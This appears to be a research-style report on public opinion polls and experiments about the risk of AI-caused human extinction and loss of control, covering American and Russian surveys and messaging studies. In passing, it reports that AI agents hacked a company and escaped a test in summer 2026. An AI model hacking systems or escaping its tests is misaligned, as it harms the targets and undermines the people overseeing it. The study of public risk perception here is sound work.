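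In an online poll from 3 to 6 November 2026, the Russian research company Russian Field and the popular science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% more justified than not, while 31% thought them exaggerated. The first two figures add up to 59%, which the newspaper rounds up to "more than 60%". Humans could lose control of AI without going extinct, so this figure isn't comparable with the American ones.

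Older Russians were the most worried, with 68% of those over 60 thinking the fears were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the AP-NORC poll, however, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. The questions differed, but the results are a reason not to assume that young people everywhere worry more about AI because they will live with it for longer.

### What the polls can't show about the cause

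The summer's incidents and warnings may have frightened people. The timing fits, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But people who already worry about AI are probably more likely to follow such news, so a link between following it and being worried wouldn't show which came first.

Some measures hardly moved over the summer. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September, after the hacking and the resignation (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. People may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their minds about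 AI in daily life, or they may already have been almost as afraid of extinction in March.

People also have to believe a warning before it can frighten them. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, but 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

The split between liberals and conservatives is just as hard to explain. Both groups lived through the same events, so the events alone can't account for it. Trump favours fast development and has dismissed the warnings, and many people may have adjusted their views to match or oppose his. Democrats may also have come to distrust AI companies for reasons unrelated to extinction, and then become more willing to believe the worst about their products. Some of the change may also have come from people who started or stopped calling themselves liberal,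 since the figures don't track the same individuals over time.

Pollsters could learn more by questioning the same people before and after an incident. They could also show AI researchers' warnings to a random half of respondents before asking everyone about extinction, and compare the two halves' answers.

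## Do distance, numbers and views about harm explain public concern about AI?

Psychologists developed most of their explanations for why people neglect catastrophes by studying refugees, floods or extinction in general. They can now check those explanations against AI, a danger that is constantly in the news. People judge AI to be worse for society than for themselves. But telling them that powerful AI will arrive sooner has done little to worry them, and nobody seems to have tested whether their concern depends on whom they think extinction would harm.

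### Bad for society, less bad for me

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally. The gap was similar among Democrats (63% and 55%) and independents (58% and 49%).

This looks like the split between personal and societal judgements that psychologists find with other risks, but the question asked whether AI was good or bad, not whether it was dangerous. An illustrator who has lost clients to AI might call it bad for her, and a student who uses it to write essays might call it good for him, without either thinking about dying. Both percentages can also be right. If AI helped 51% of people a little and hurt 49% a lot, it would be good for most people but bad for society.

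In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 Americans about risk more directly (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Respondents rated how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, for the average American and for themselves. The table shows the share who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale.

| | Society | Average American | You personally |
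|---|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | 48.6% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is risky | 40.3% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| AI is beneficial | 25.5% | 22.7% | 25.3% |

Twice as many people saw a high risk to society as to themselves. Part of the gap looks like unrealistic optimism, since people rated the average American's risk higher than their own. But the larger part is between the risk they saw to society and the risk they saw to the average American, which optimism about oneself can't explain. Some people may have been thinking of dangers such as rigged elections, which can damage a country without doing much to any one person.

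People see no such gap between AI's benefits to society and its benefits to themselves. Under the impersonal impact hypothesis, news changes people's views of society more than their views of their own lives. The hypothesis doesn't obviously predict the missing gap, because people hear about AI's benefits from the news too. But many people also use AI and can judge its benefits for themselves, whereas few have been seriously hurt by it.

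The same pattern appears with jobs. Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* reports a November 2025 poll in which 58% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over five years, and only 10% expected the opposite. Yet among those with a job, 29% were not at all concerned about losing it to AI, and 12% were extremely concerned. In the September 2026 CBS News poll, workers tended to expect fewer jobs overall, but more of them expected AI to make their own job easier than expected it to make their job harder.

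Most workers could be right that AI will eliminate jobs and that their own job is safe, because AI could eliminate only one job in ten. But extinction would include everyone, so anyone who thinks AI will probably cause it within ten years has to think AI will probably kill them, unless they expect to die of something else first.

None of these polls asked people whether AI might kill them personally. A pollster could ask half the sample how likely AI is to kill everyone in the next ten years, and the other half how likely it is to kill them personally in the same period. The second group should give answers at least as high, because AI could also kill them in a smaller disaster. If their answers were lower, people would be treating even extinction as something that happens to others.

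### Likelihood and numbers

The October 2026 poll also asked which consequences of AI's growth were a "high risk".

| Possible consequence | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction, the worst outcome, comes last, probably because most people took "high risk" to mean "likely", not because they are numb to large numbers of deaths. AI agents had already hacked a company that summer, so it is reasonable to think hacking more likely than extinction. The third of people who rated extinction a high risk is also a large share, about the same as the 34% who thought there was a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier.

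To test numbing, researchers have to ask about likelihood and severity separately. Hoes and Gilardi did this in three experiments on the effects of news headlines (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

They wanted to know whether warnings about extinction make people forget about problems that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific: 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

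In the third experiment, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened. They thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally.

This is the closest thing to evidence of numbing in research on AI. Extinction would be a far bigger event than an increase in misinformation, so people who responded to the size of the harm should have rated extinction's impact much higher. However, a ten-point scale leaves little room to show the difference, since somebody who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. "Significant" is also vague, and people may apply it to anything that would be in the news for a long time. A better experiment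 would keep the cause the same and change only the number of deaths.

### Do warnings about extinction work?

The next table shows, in points, how much reading the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with reading no headlines. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they tested.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
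|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause it. The effect was 0.28, as if about one reader in four had moved up by one point and the rest hadn't changed their minds. This is modest, but people had read only five headlines.

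The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Concern fell by 0.42 points in May, but the drop narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment found no sign of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that this result is about individual people. Governments and funders could still neglect present harms because of talk about extinction, since they have to divide limited money and staff.

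All three experiments took place in 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's agents hacked a company and an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fears of extinction. The same headlines might have more effect now because they seem more believable, or less effect because most people have already heard the warnings.

A longer argument may change people's minds more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees before and after a March 2026 talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs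 and none raised it.

The respondents had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more. The survey also had no comparison group, so some may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speakers hoped to hear. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but it started too high to rise much. The survey therefore can't show whether people who come to think extinction more likely also give it higher priority. That didn't happen when Coleman's team tried to change Americans' priorities.

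### The reasons people give

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. In a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then recruited another 1,101 people and, in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One answer could contain several reasons.

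| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

Most of the reasons for rejecting the statement are about how likely or urgent the danger is. None of these categories is about whether extinction would be bad. People could reject the statement without claiming that unborn people don't count or that humanity has no interests.

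The answers are only a rough guide to why people disagreed, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, because people often don't know the real causes of their opinions and make up reasons afterwards. The statement's wording also affected the answers, because it mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected that these were worse. Some of those people might still have supported measures to make AI safer.

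Distance in time mattered to some people in 2023. Many who said AI wasn't a threat yet seemed to think this settled the matter, as if there would be plenty of time to act later. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that humanity was still here 39 years later. This is a reasonable point about past forecasts, but not about systems that didn't exist in 1984.

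Others found it hard to see how a computer program could kill everyone. They said AI only does what people program it to do, or that somebody could switch it off. As late as October 2025, 41.5% of the Americans surveyed by Eom and colleagues at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do, and about 33% disagreed. Fewer people may believe this since OpenAI's agents escaped a test in summer 2026. If so, concern could have risen without anyone changing their mind about the value of future lives.

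Distrust of the people giving the warnings may also affect concern about AI. In 2023, only 23% of American adults trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, according to Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*. Someone who distrusts a company might dismiss its warnings as advertising, or might be more afraid of what it is building.

The messenger might also help explain differences between the parties. In the October 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Both groups would face the same disaster at the same time and with the same number of deaths, so neither distance nor numbers can explain that gap. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", and his view probably carries more weight with Republicans.

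People may also ignore a danger because they feel they can't do anything about it. Rethink Priorities' categories don't include this reason, but somebody who felt powerless could still agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority. Americans seem to think somebody can act. In October 2026, two thirds said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, including 54% of Republicans. This fits the public-good explanation, in which people do little themselves but want the government to make everyone contribute.

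### Jobs and children

Campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw on this kind of research in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to argue that warning the public about extinction is a poor way to build support for regulating AI. They think people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about things unlike anything they have experienced.

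The Seismic Foundation wants to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025, its researchers and their colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

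Warnings about extinction may still have an effect. The test forced people to choose between six messages, which shows the ones they prefer, but even the least popular could persuade people who would otherwise have read nothing. No one in the test signed a petition or wrote to a politician, either. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk changed what people thought AI could do.

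Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, even though extinction would kill more people than almost any attack with such weapons. That suggests the number of deaths wasn't what made a message compelling. Trippenbach and his colleagues would probably say that people find it easier to picture a bomb than an AI takeover because they have seen photographs of Hiroshima. The test can't show whether this explanation is right, since the themes differed in many ways.

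The results for jobs also suggest that making a danger personal may not be enough to make people act politically. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. A worker who feels threatened may take a course instead of campaigning for regulation. People can't protect themselves individually from extinction in this way, so personal fear of it might lead them to politics more readily, or they might find nothing they can do about it.

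### Ten years instead of centuries

Many arguments about extinction assume that it will happen far in the future, to people who don't exist yet. Some researchers who warn about AI say it could happen within the next ten years, which changes both how people perceive the risk and the ethical questions it raises.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Each person's risk of dying this way would then average about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times an American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. Even if we discount future deaths by 3% a year, a death in ten years still counts about 74% as much as a death today.

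Anyone who accepts this estimate has reason to worry, even if they care only about themselves, because nearly everyone who would die is already alive. Doubts about whether we can harm people who are never born therefore can't justify ignoring the danger.

Beliefs about future people could still affect how much priority the danger gets. If only deaths count, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone is about 11% worse than a 10% chance that a pandemic kills nine people in ten, but it could be many times worse if the survivors' descendants count too, as in Parfit's comparison of the two wars. So we expect beliefs about later generations to matter more when people compare catastrophes than when they decide whether to worry about one.

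But it isn't clear that a short deadline makes people feel more threatened. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with job losses in an experiment on 2,440 Americans, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They told different groups that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date. Those who read an earlier date generally weren't more worried about job losses, or more willing to limit automation or pay for retraining.

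The survey took place in March 2024, so the earliest date was only about two years away. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry, perhaps because people found it more believable. We would expect the opposite if people feared mainly for their own jobs, because anyone over 31 at the time would be past 67 by 2060. An early date may make a danger more personal but the forecast harder to believe, and these two effects may cancel out.

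The experiment was about job loss rather than extinction, and people who expect to find another job have less reason to care about losing their current one. Still, it gives reason not to assume that people will panic when they hear that AI could kill everyone within ten years, because they may doubt the claim.

In Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median American respondent expected superintelligence to exist in five years. So AI can't have ranked low among Americans' concerns mainly because they thought the technology was centuries away. Other countries may differ. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that the Swedish public thought transformative AI developments were unlikely, and that people who knew more about AI tended to expect advanced capabilities later.

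There are ways to make a danger feel closer besides changing its date. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about a disruption to their own life, with an AI system suggesting details based on their job, family and circumstances. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same issue or wrote about something unrelated.

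Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, and by similar amounts (0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites). But support for policies rose by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites. The researchers had expected a bigger effect for satellites because the issue is less politically divisive, though they also measured attitudes differently in the two experiments. People who knew little about an issue tended to change more.

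This shows that a risk can come to feel much closer without changing what people want done about it. If political division is the reason, AI extinction may now be more like science funding than satellites, because liberals and conservatives have moved apart on it. Extinction would also be an odd subject for a story, because people can imagine what they would do after a week without maps or card payments, but no one would be alive after extinction.

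### Does it matter whom people think extinction harms?

No study seems to have tested whether people's beliefs about harm to species or future people change how worried they are about AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, from beliefs about AI's power to signing a petition, but none concerned either belief. The Seismic test included messages about children, but it doesn't show whether beliefs about harm to future people matter, because focus groups associated those messages with tragedies involving young people who were already alive, and nobody disputes that living people can be harmed.

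Any link between these beliefs and public concern about AI is therefore conjecture. The most plausible explanation is that people who care about humanity's future worry more because they think they have more to lose. Schubert found that people devoted to reducing existential risk usually think extinction is uniquely bad, which is consistent with this explanation. But his questions weren't about AI, and these people may have adopted the belief after they started worrying.

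Cause and effect could also be reversed. People who become frightened of AI for their own sake may then look for larger reasons to oppose it, and find the loss of future generations a good one. Either process would produce the same correlation in a survey taken at a single moment.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could remind a random half of participants that humanity might otherwise have a long and good future, as Schubert did. Each participant would also read one of two versions of a warning that AI might cause extinction, either in ten years or in 300. Researchers could then ask how worried participants were and how much they would spend on prevention. If future people matter to public concern, the reminder should increase it most in the 300-year version, where nobody alive today would be among the dead. If the reminder made no difference in that version,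 it would be hard to argue that the much larger concern about AI in the next decade depends on concern for future people.
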